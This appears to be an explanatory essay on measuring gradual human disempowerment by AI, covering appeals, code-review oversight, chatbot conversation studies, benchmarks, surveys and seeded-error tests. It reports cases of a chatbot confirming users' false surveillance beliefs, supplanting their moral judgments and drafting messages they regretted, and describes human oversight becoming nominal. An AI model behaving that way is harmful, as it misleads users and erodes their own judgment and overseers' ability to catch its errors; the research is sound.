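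A high success rate alone wouldn't show that an AI appeal service works. About 81% of Medicare Advantage appeals already succeed, so a company could truthfully advertise an 80% success rate there without improving any appeals. The success rate could also fall while patients become better off. If AI doubled the share of denials that people appeal to 23%, and only 60% of those appeals succeeded, insurers would reverse 13.8% of all denials instead of 9.3%.

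A chatbot that only writes the letter also leaves out much of what the SNAP specialists did, such as collecting documents and answering the agency's questions. And it can't help someone who hasn't opened the envelope. If the number of appeals doubled, Medicare Advantage insurers would receive almost half a million more a year. Without more reviewers, patients would wait longer or each appeal would get less attention.

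### People whose job is to check the machine

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally couldn't provide the oversight the policies required, and that the policies made faulty systems look more legitimate than they were. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm that depends on it.

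Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, raise a similar concern about current rules, including the AI Act. They argue that a person whose job is to approve what a computer has already decided may provide only "a veneer of human oversight". To provide real oversight, the person must be able to detect failures, which usually requires understanding the system's inputs and outputs and how it responds to changes. Article 14 requires systems to be designed to allow much of this, and the Act also requires organisations to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, so an officer with a hundred claims to decide could have no chance to use any of the listed powers.

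The Digital Omnibus also weakened a duty on training. Organisations previously had to do what they could to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. The EU made the change because it found the earlier duty too burdensome, especially for small companies.

Software companies keep unusually good records of human checking. A programmer who wants to change a program normally submits a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it is *merged* into the main version. The reviewer can object, much as an officer can override a recommendation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026.

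In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

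The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

People reviewed more pull requests in total, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 by April 2026. People reviewed about 89 of the original 100 and 211 of the later 310, and commented on about 39 and 65 respectively. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

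This doesn't seem to have caused obvious mistakes at the company. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. Perhaps the lost reviews hadn't been catching much. Even before the target, more than half of the pull requests that people reviewed got no comment, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

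However, the merge rate is poor evidence of quality, because more lenient reviewers approve more changes. Developers will undo a bad change only if somebody notices the problem, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. They studied a single company, where conditions for using AI were especially favourable.

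Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without an explicit review. Across the 332 active projects in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed AI changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8 percentage points. But there was no consistent gap when each contributor counted equally, so the difference may come mostly from people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

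Skipping a review can also be a sensible decision. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of AI agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code, and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the figure was between 8% and 14% for every type. The projects seem to have focused their reviews on the AI changes that could do the most damage.

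Programmers have advantages over benefits officers in overseeing AI. They can test a change, and a serious bug will often make the program fail in a way that users report. Benefits officers hear about a wrongly refused claim only if the claimant appeals, so when claimants don't appeal, it is also harder for officers to learn when they should override the system.

The software company could still decide to have people read and comment on 39% of its pull requests, as before. But at the current volume, reviewers would have to comment on almost twice as many as they do now. The company would need to find more reviewers, give the existing ones more time, or produce less code and miss its target.

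## What conversation logs and surveys can show

Appeals and overrides leave a record only when somebody disagrees with a decision. Someone who lets a chatbot make a decision for her has nothing to appeal, but the company that runs it has a log of the conversation.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from the ratings and summaries of similar cases.

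### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

The study looks for three kinds of distortion:

- *Reality distortion* gives a user false beliefs. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users that they were right about being under surveillance and treated technical glitches as proof.
- *Value judgment distortion* replaces a user's moral judgment with the chatbot's. Some users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted Claude's verdict.
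- *Action distortion* replaces a user's own choices in matters that depend on her values. Some people had Claude write their romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what she did next, so the researchers rated each conversation's *potential* for distortion, from none to severe.

Severe potential for reality distortion, which concerns people's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for action distortion, which concerns people handing over decisions, was rarer, at one in 6,000 according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. When moderate cases are included, potential for action distortion was more common. It appeared in at least 13,172 conversations (0.9%), compared with about 7,200 (0.5%) for reality distortion.

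About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. About 0.048% contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the harm, since people who regret a message may not come back to tell the chatbot.

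### How reliable the ratings are

A small Claude model first filtered out conversations with no apparent relevance, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated those. To check its ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. The model's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A separate check showed that the filter had wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

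That may be accurate enough to compare conversations about relationships with those about software, where the rates differ about eightfold. It is much less reassuring for the rarest category, whose 0.076% rate represents about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated one in 150 of the filtered conversations as severe, there would be about 735 false cases, nearly two thirds of the total. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

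Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025.

Part of this rise could have happened without any change in how people use Claude. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 500 are complaints about faulty code and 30 involve potential distortion. If Claude gets better at coding and the complaints fall to 100, the share with potential distortion rises from 3% to 5%, although there are still 30. A change like this can't explain the whole rise, because the rates also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

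Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for distortion. They did so even when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. The high ratings fit Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval, but they are for single conversations, not reliance that builds up over months.

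If Anthropic trained Claude only to earn approval, these conversations might become more common. The researchers tested this with one of the models that companies use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, picking the model's highest-ranked answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

### Lost skills that matter on one day

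Sharma and colleagues call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. The definition concerns what happens in a particular case, not what the person is able to do. In their example, someone wants to protect a forest from a development project but has little time, so she asks an AI to write her comment to the authorities. The comment misrepresents her position. She was disempowered even though she had an option she could use, which was to write an accurate comment herself.

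An officer who has never learned to work out a household's income isn't situationally disempowered if the system gives her the right figure and she decides the claim as she thinks she should. A colleague who knows how to work it out but accepts a wrong figure is situationally disempowered. So we can't use the study's rates to estimate how many people have lost the ability to manage alone.

The authors also argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, judge by their own values, or act on them. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has lost a skill without losing power. This seems right for many skills.

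The benefits office is a harder case. Suppose an officer can no longer work out income from irregular payslips, but the system has done it correctly for five years. On Monday she has the right figures and makes the decisions she would want to make. On Tuesday a faulty update arrives, and she refuses families who qualify. If we judge only by how each day turned out, she became disempowered overnight, although her skills were the same on both days.

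She arguably needed the skill on Monday too, because without it she couldn't have told whether Monday's figures were right. She also won't notice on Tuesday that anything has changed, whereas a sailor who loses the satellite signal at least knows it is gone.

If we count every skill that might be useful in some emergency, losing almost any skill counts as disempowering. So we have to consider how likely the AI system is to fail and how much harm would follow, and we can't estimate these from a transcript of an ordinary day. If an office's system fails in one week out of every 200, a researcher who studies one random week has a 99.5% chance of missing the failure.

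This is a limit of the study's method more than a mistake. The researchers say they would like to measure every form of disempowerment, but privacy restrictions confined them to single conversations.

### Scoring the chatbot

Another approach is to test how chatbots behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support a person's ability to shape her own future. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and another OpenAI model, o3, to score the replies.

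| Behaviour | What the test checks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Whether the model asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Whether it respects an odd preference, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Whether it points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Whether it leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
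| Encourage learning | Whether it guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Whether it declines to be the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Of all the developers' models, Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe today's chatbots.

The six behaviours may not all support agency. An experienced user may want a direct answer rather than a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. When 468 people scored a sample of replies, they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The scoring model's agreement with the human average was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the benchmark as an objective measure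 of agency.

Even a perfect benchmark of this kind would measure only the AI tool, because no real user takes part. In one test message, a statistics student asks for guidance without the answer, and a model that gives the answer loses seven of its ten points. But a full score doesn't show that a student would learn anything. Showing that takes an exam, like the one in Bastani's experiment with mathematics tutors. Scores can also change when a new model comes out, even though users' abilities haven't changed. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%.

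The scores could still be a useful warning of what might happen to users. An office choosing between two systems would have reason to prefer the one that asks about missing payslips.

### Asking people about their dependence

Researchers can also ask users directly through surveys. One questionnaire, the LLM-D12, measures dependence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It separately scores *instrumental dependency*, or reliance on a chatbot to get things done, and *relationship dependency*, or emotional attachment to it. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) finds that people who use chatbots several times a day score higher on instrumental dependency than those who use them less than daily, but not on relationship dependency. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency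 Scale* (2026) stresses that the questionnaire doesn't diagnose addiction.

It also doesn't test whether someone could do a task acceptably without AI. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day might score high and still be able to write good code alone. A benefits officer who can't decide a claim without her office's system might score low because she never thinks of it as a chatbot.

In a 2026 survey of American health workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of doctors said they were concerned about deskilling (Wolters Kluwer, *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, 2026). The question printed in the report, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", doesn't specify whose skills, so a doctor could say she was concerned because she worried about her younger colleagues. News coverage nevertheless described the respondents as afraid of losing their own skills. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report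 AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* reports that 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among medical students and doctors in training.

Wolters Kluwer also sells reference tools that doctors use to check medical information, so it has a commercial interest in concern about unreliable AI. Its *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 73% of doctors and nurses felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Their confidence may be justified, but the survey didn't test it by asking them to judge any answers.

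In a survey of 299 employees at UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools, most respondents felt confident in AI output after a brief review, though they decided for themselves what counted as "brief". Daily users were the most likely to report deferring to AI and having difficulty working without it. Daily use may have weakened their skills, or people who already found the work difficult may have turned to AI more often. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it took place at a single point in time and didn't test anyone's performance.

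### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can misjudge how AI affects their work even right after doing it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial with programmers, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

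Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, and the trial relied on the hours they reported, many of which could be compared with screen recordings. But they misjudged the difference AI made. To judge that, a developer has to compare the task she did with AI to a version she never did, the same task without AI. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it feel faster.

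The slowdown was found in a small group of experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. Newer tools may well save such developers time. METR's follow-up couldn't settle whether they do, partly because many developers refused to work without AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that METR called its result for new recruits "very weak evidence".

The misjudgment still matters for surveys about skill, because an officer who says she could decide claims without the system is also imagining work she hasn't done, perhaps for years. The trial doesn't show whether she is more likely to overestimate or underestimate herself. The student in Oh and colleagues' study who doubted that she could code without ChatGPT might have been more capable than she thought.

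### What never appears in a log

The conversation study also doesn't show how often AI makes people more capable, because it looked for harm and didn't count benefits. If a claimant uses Claude to write an appeal and wins, the reported rates don't reflect what she gained. Anthropic says that Claude's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases and often empowering, which is plausible, but the study didn't measure this.

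Conversation logs miss much of what people do with a chatbot's answers. If one user emails a draft unchanged and another spends an hour rewriting it, their logs look the same unless they come back and mention it. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person who asked for a decision in December had been asking for one every day since spring.

Refusals that people never attempt don't appear in a chatbot's log or in the office's record of overrides. For example, a claimant who doesn't know she can appeal won't ask a chatbot to help her appeal.

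Logs also record what people say about their abilities, but they don't test those abilities. One summary in the study describes users who asked whether to shower or eat first and said things like "my brain cannot hold structure alone". They were clearly in distress, but a transcript can't show what they could have managed without the chatbot.

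## How a metric could detect rights that survive but cannot be used

Override logs, appeal records, transcripts and surveys all leave out what people could do if they had to. A metric for a gradual loss of influence would need to capture that, and according to Moon and Boudreaux, no widely accepted metric exists yet. Researchers have proposed several, and two older fields, aviation and the study of women's legal rights, have dealt with parts of the same problem.

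### AI's share of decisions, spending and culture

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP as a category distinct from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. The cultural indicators include how much widely consumed content AI creates and how common close relationships with AI are. The political indicators include AI's role in courts and policymaking, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

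Some of these figures can be compared with their past values. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, so a lasting fall to 40% would be hard to dismiss as noise. The fall would also matter in itself, since the argument is that people have influence partly because the economy needs their work. GDP could keep growing while people's share of economic decisions shrank, so it might not reveal this loss.

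*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. The benefits office's system makes a recommendation on every claim from the first day, so AI's share of recommendations is 100% in both the first year and the fifth, and the figure can't show that the officers have lost anything. When claimants start writing their appeals with chatbots, AI's share of the letters rises, although the claimants have gained an option. Boudreaux similarly says in his interview with RAND that his own agency has in many ways grown because AI lets him build apps and simulations.

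Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include how to tell helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and where the tipping points are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Long-running studies might then detect it before its worst effects.

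Adoption figures are probably most useful for deciding where to look. If AI systems suddenly start making most of a ministry's spending decisions, somebody should find out whether the officials there can still judge those decisions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests interviewing the people involved and checking whether they can predict what the system will do. For example, an officer could write down what she expects the system to recommend on ten claims before seeing its answers. If her guesses are poor, she may be slow to notice when an update changes the system's behaviour.

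### Planting errors to see who catches them

The same post proposes sending overseers examples they should flag and counting how many they miss, which is a seeded-error test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of test with a checklist as ways to enforce Article 14 of the AI Act. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button, whether overseers have had suitable training, and whether somebody has told them about the tendency to trust AI too much. The benefits office could meet all these requirements in its fifth year.

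*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements like this "fictional human oversight". It recommends looking at how good reviewers' overrides are, how often reviewers escalate a case, and whether they were able to change outcomes. Langer and colleagues favour a combination of checklists and practical tests. They warn that tests are expensive, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

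Airports have run seeded-error tests for years. Software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and records whether the security officer presses a button to report them. The officer learns immediately whether the threat was fictional. The EU requires extra training for officers whose detection rate falls below a set threshold.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at one European airport over four years to find how many tests it takes to measure an officer's skill rather than luck. Reliability, the share of the variation between officers' scores that reflects real differences between them, reached 0.7 after about 100 tests, provided the images weren't too easy.

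A score of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues cite advice to require at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a result has consequences for an individual. They found that a standard formula predicts how reliability rises with more tests. If r is the reliability of a test and somebody makes the test k times as long, then

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 tests give 0.7, it takes about 171 to reach 0.8 and about 386 to reach 0.9. A benefits officer who decides 100 claims a week, three of them seeded, would need 33 weeks to complete 100 tests and about two and a half years to complete 386. If the X-ray figures also hold for claims, seeded errors are a slow way to judge one officer but a much faster way to judge an office. Twenty officers would produce 240 results in four weeks, enough to estimate the office's overall detection rate to within about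 six percentage points.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers who did better on the fictional threats were more likely to catch the real items too. This is good evidence for seeded tests, although an earlier study found only a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Seeding benefits claims with test errors may be harder than seeding luggage scans with fake threats. A gun in an X-ray is a threat whatever else is in the bag, whereas a wrong income figure might look ordinary. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made silent mistakes. Participants who missed the silent mistakes were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of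 the defect but misread it. An office that seeded only obvious errors would therefore overestimate how well its officers catch mistakes, and asking them how sure they felt wouldn't correct the estimate.

Even a good seeded test covers only part of an override. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such tests concentrate on expected failures. They also ignore institutional incentives, such as fear of liability or a slow response to problems the reviewer correctly identified. If an officer flags a faulty recommendation and her supervisor leaves it in a queue for three months, she passes the test but the family still goes without money. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the related complaint that most research on oversight is either largely conceptual or tests people on mainly artificial checking tasks.

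### Whether people could take the work back

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to benchmark their *reversibility capacity*, or ability to restore human decision-making. This ability depends on keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating together. They also want minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. But an organisation could easily meet a minimum with people who approve everything, so it also needs to test those people's ability.

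RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. An audit of the model could identify risks in advance, but it couldn't distinguish the benefits office in its first year from the same office in its fifth. The AI system might be identical in both years, so finding the difference requires testing the office itself.

The most direct test is a *withdrawal drill*, a planned period of work without the AI. Aviation offers the best-known precedent for keeping people ready to work this way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American airlines. Its *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* requires pilot training to emphasise manual handling and include tasks such as recovering from a stall. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds recommended practices. According to a US paper submitted to ICAO,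 the United Nations aviation agency, flightpath management includes flying manually, managing automated systems and monitoring what the aircraft is doing.

In 2009, faulty airspeed readings caused the automatic systems on Air France flight 447 to hand control back to the crew. The pilots had full authority to fly the aircraft by hand throughout, but it stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* treats the accident as a case of skill loss through automation. However, the passage it quotes from the accident report lists the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause, so part of the problem may have been a skill the pilots never acquired.

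Skills don't all fade at the same speed. Trattner cites research by Casner and colleagues (2014) that found that flying skills pilots rarely practised had declined, especially cognitive ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. If the same applies to office work, an officer might still fill in the old forms quickly but no longer know which payslips to count. A drill that recorded only how many claims she finished would not detect this.

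Aviation is a better precedent for maintaining skill than for measuring it, because a training requirement doesn't show how well pilots fly afterwards. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons keep their ability to work without AI and have it assessed periodically. The benefits office has no such assessment.

### Scoring the law and its use separately

Since 2024, the World Bank has scored laws on women's economic opportunities separately from how well those laws work. Its *Women, Business and the Law 2026* (2026) covers 190 economies and ten topics, from safety and pay to childcare and pensions. Each economy gets one score for its laws, another for the policies and services that support them, and a third for how well experts think the state enforces the laws.

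The World Bank's *Women's Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half Enforced Globally* (2026) reports world average scores of 67 out of 100 for laws, 47 for supporting systems and 53 for enforcement. Women in nearly every economy can start a business on the same legal terms as men, but only about half of economies promote equal access to credit. A woman who can't get a loan may have the legal right to start a business but no way to use it.

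The separate scores can move in opposite directions. BusinessWorld reports that the Philippines' score for laws rose from 70 to 72.5 and its score for supporting systems from 54.2 to 77.4, while its enforcement score fell to 54. An average of the three could easily have risen, hiding the decline in enforcement.

This is close to what a metric for AI dependence needs, but the enforcement score comes from surveys of legal experts, who may be wrong about what happens to a woman who tries to use the law. The three scores also use different scales, so the gap between 67 and 53 doesn't mean that 14% of women's rights fail in practice. An office can get better evidence about its own staff by watching them try to use their rights.

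### The benefits office in numbers

The metric below is an illustration, not a published index, and all its numbers are invented. It scores the benefits office in year 0, when the system is new and the officers still have their old skills, and again in year 5.

| Measure | Year 0 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights that exist | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Override: seeded errors that officers catch | 80% | 24% |
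| Appeal: wrongly refused claimants who win, if officers missed the error | 28% | 6% |
| Cancel: share of normal volume handled in a one-week drill | 90% | 35% |

The appeal figure combines three steps. In year 0, 80% of these claimants know they may appeal, half of those who know file an appeal, and 70% of those who file win:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

By year 5 fewer people know, fewer of them file, and the reviewers are worse at spotting the mistake:

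0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06

Overrides and appeals are successive chances to correct the same mistake, so we can combine them. When the system wrongly recommends a refusal, either an officer catches it, or she misses it and the claimant wins on appeal:

- Year 0: 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.28) = 0.856
- Year 5: 0.24 + (0.76 × 0.06) = 0.286

The chance that somebody corrects a wrong refusal has fallen from 85.6% in year 0 to 28.6% in year 5. Out of 1,000 wrong refusals, the number that would go uncorrected has risen from 144 to 714.

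Each safeguard had been making up for weaknesses in the other. If only the appeals had got worse, the chance of correction would have fallen about 4 points, to 81.2%. If only the officers had got worse, it would have fallen about 40 points, to 45.3%. With both worse, it fell 57 points, because a broken appeals process does much more damage when officers let most mistakes through.

The drill measures how much of its normal volume an office can handle without the system. An office that handles 90% builds up a backlog of one week's claims after ten weeks, while one that handles 35% builds up six and a half weeks' worth. The first office could cancel its contract and hire a few people, but the second probably couldn't cancel without leaving many families waiting for money.

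These figures measure the office's ability to correct mistakes, not how many it makes. If the system improved and wrongly recommended 200 refusals instead of 1,000, about 143 of them would stand in year 5. Claimants would then be no worse off than in year 0, though they would still be more exposed to a bad update.

The appeal figures would also be hard to obtain. They can't come from seeded errors, because the office has to remove those before a refusal letter reaches a real family. Someone independent would have to decide a random sample of real refusals again. If 5% of refusals are wrong, finding 100 wrong ones means going through about 2,000 files. By year 5 the office may have nobody who can do that, so it would need outside experts or former officers to find out how much it has lost. Langer and colleagues point out that some requirements, such as fairness, may have no agreed right answer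 to test against.

### An average, a minimum or a profile

Officials will want a single number, and either the average or the minimum of the three practical scores would have shown the decline that the count of rights did not. The average falls from 66 to 22, and the minimum falls from 28 to 6. Both are less useful for deciding what to do next.

Suppose that after year 5 the office considers two fixes. It could keep a pool of temporary staff on call, which would raise its drill score to 95% but would not improve everyday decisions. Or it could retrain its officers and give them more time per claim, so that they again catch 80% of seeded errors.

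| | Year 0 | Year 5 | With temporary staff | With officers' skill restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 66 | 22 | 42 | 40 |
| Minimum | 28 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Profile (override, appeal, cancel) | 80, 28, 90 | 24, 6, 35 | 24, 6, 95 | 80, 6, 35 |
| Chance of correcting a wrong refusal | 85.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 81.2% |

The average is about the same after either repair, although one rescues most of the wrongly refused claimants and the other rescues none. The minimum doesn't change with either repair, because appeals are still at 6%. The minimum is better suited to cases where every option has to work, but here good overrides can partly make up for poor appeals.

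A profile, which reports the three scores side by side, avoids both problems. But it makes offices harder to rank, and a manager can draw attention to whichever score looks best. The most sensible report is probably a profile with a minimum for each score, set before anyone sees the results. It could also include the chance of correction, which combines two of the scores into a figure with a plain meaning. Averaging in the drill score would not produce such a figure, because the percentage of claims handled and the percentage of mistakes corrected measure different things.

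### Why false overrides count too

An officer who overrode every recommendation would catch 100% of seeded errors but would also reverse every correct decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that effective oversight must reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

Suppose the system gets 50 of every 1,000 claims wrong. An officer who catches 80% of these corrects 40. If she also wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 sound recommendations, she creates 19 new mistakes, so total errors fall from 50 to 29. If she wrongly overrides 10%, she creates 95, and the total rises to 105. An officer who catches only 24% of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its sound recommendations corrects 12 mistakes but makes 19, raising the total to 57.

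Overriding well also becomes harder as the system improves. If the system makes only 10 mistakes per 1,000 claims, an officer who catches 80% of them must wrongly override fewer than about 0.8% of its correct decisions to fix more mistakes than she adds. She may then do better to concentrate on a few types of claim where the system is weak.

A simple correction is to subtract the false-override rate from the catch rate. Someone who overrides a random 20% of recommendations catches 20% of errors and wrongly reverses 20% of sound decisions, so she scores zero. To calculate this, testers must also include claims whose recommendations they know are right. The standard airport system doesn't produce a false-alarm rate, but a version that inserts images of whole bags can if some of the bags are harmless. The corrected score still treats all mistakes as equal, although wrongly refusing a poor family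 is usually worse than wrongly paying one.

### Telling contentment from inability

Some people leave an option unused because they are satisfied. The seeded test and the drill partly get around this because participants are told to try the option, but nobody can instruct claimants to appeal.

The best available method is to offer help at random, as researchers did with food assistance in Pennsylvania. Suppose 12% of refused claimants appeal without help. The office offers a randomly chosen half of them a person who will explain the decision and prepare the appeal. In that half, 36% appeal, and they win as often as those who appeal without help. Then about 24 in every 100 refused claimants are dissatisfied with the decision but appeal only if offered help, and their cases are about as good as those of people who appeal without it. The same approach could work for officers if a manager gave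 a random half of them an hour a day that doesn't count towards their targets, then checked whether they caught more errors.

This method gives only a minimum, because those who still don't appeal may be content or may face an obstacle the helper didn't remove. A pushy helper could also produce appeals from people who would rather have left the matter alone. No good test exists for people who have lowered their expectations so far that they no longer want help. Offering help for longer might reveal some of them, but someone who refuses it year after year looks the same as someone who is satisfied.

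### Which losses to count

Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, so a metric that counted every fading skill would give constant warnings. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could be different, because a calculator still needs a person who understands when and how to use it, while AI can increasingly work that out too. Their argument doesn't show that any particular skill matters.

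A practical answer is to test whether people can use their options, instead of testing their skills. During a drill, officers could have calculators, spreadsheets and the rulebook. If they decide claims well with these, it doesn't matter that they can't add up a column by hand. But if they fail because they can't tell which income to count, that skill matters, because they need it to use their right to override. Somebody still has to decide which options deserve protection. The law already lists three for the benefits office, but there is no such list for a whole culture.

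The same difficulty arises over whether an option counts if people need AI to use it. For experiments, Trattner proposes stating in advance which aids people may use, and an office could test several conditions. Officers might catch 24% of errors alone and 70% with a checking tool from a different company. The 70% figure is relevant if the office's supplier goes bankrupt, and the 24% figure if an outage takes down every AI service at once. But if the checking tool and the benefits system run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes, and the tool could approve the errors it is supposed to catch. Testers would need to include errors caused by a shared fault, which they may not know how to produce.

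Results also depend on the baseline. In Trattner's invented example, people who practised checking claims with AI later score 70% when working alone. People who practised without AI also score 70%, and people who didn't practise score 60%. The AI group has lost nothing compared with the second group and gained 10 points compared with the third. Comparing the benefits office with how it was in year 0 shows what has changed, but part of the change could have happened anyway, for example because the rules became more complicated. Comparing it with a similar office that never bought the system would help to show how much of the change the system caused. A fixed standard, such as deciding every urgent claim within a week, shows whether the office can do what claimants need, whatever the cause.

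An office can report all three if it tests its officers before the system arrives. An office that didn't can only start testing now, when it may already have lost a good deal. The comparison with other offices will also get harder as fewer of them work without AI.

Nobody has a satisfactory baseline for whole societies. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. David Manheim comments that disempowerment implies losing control that people have now, and that nobody has properly defined this control. Even a large majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a company switch off a data centre, let alone quickly. A metric with full control as its baseline would count limits that already existed as losses caused by AI.

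### What testing does to an office

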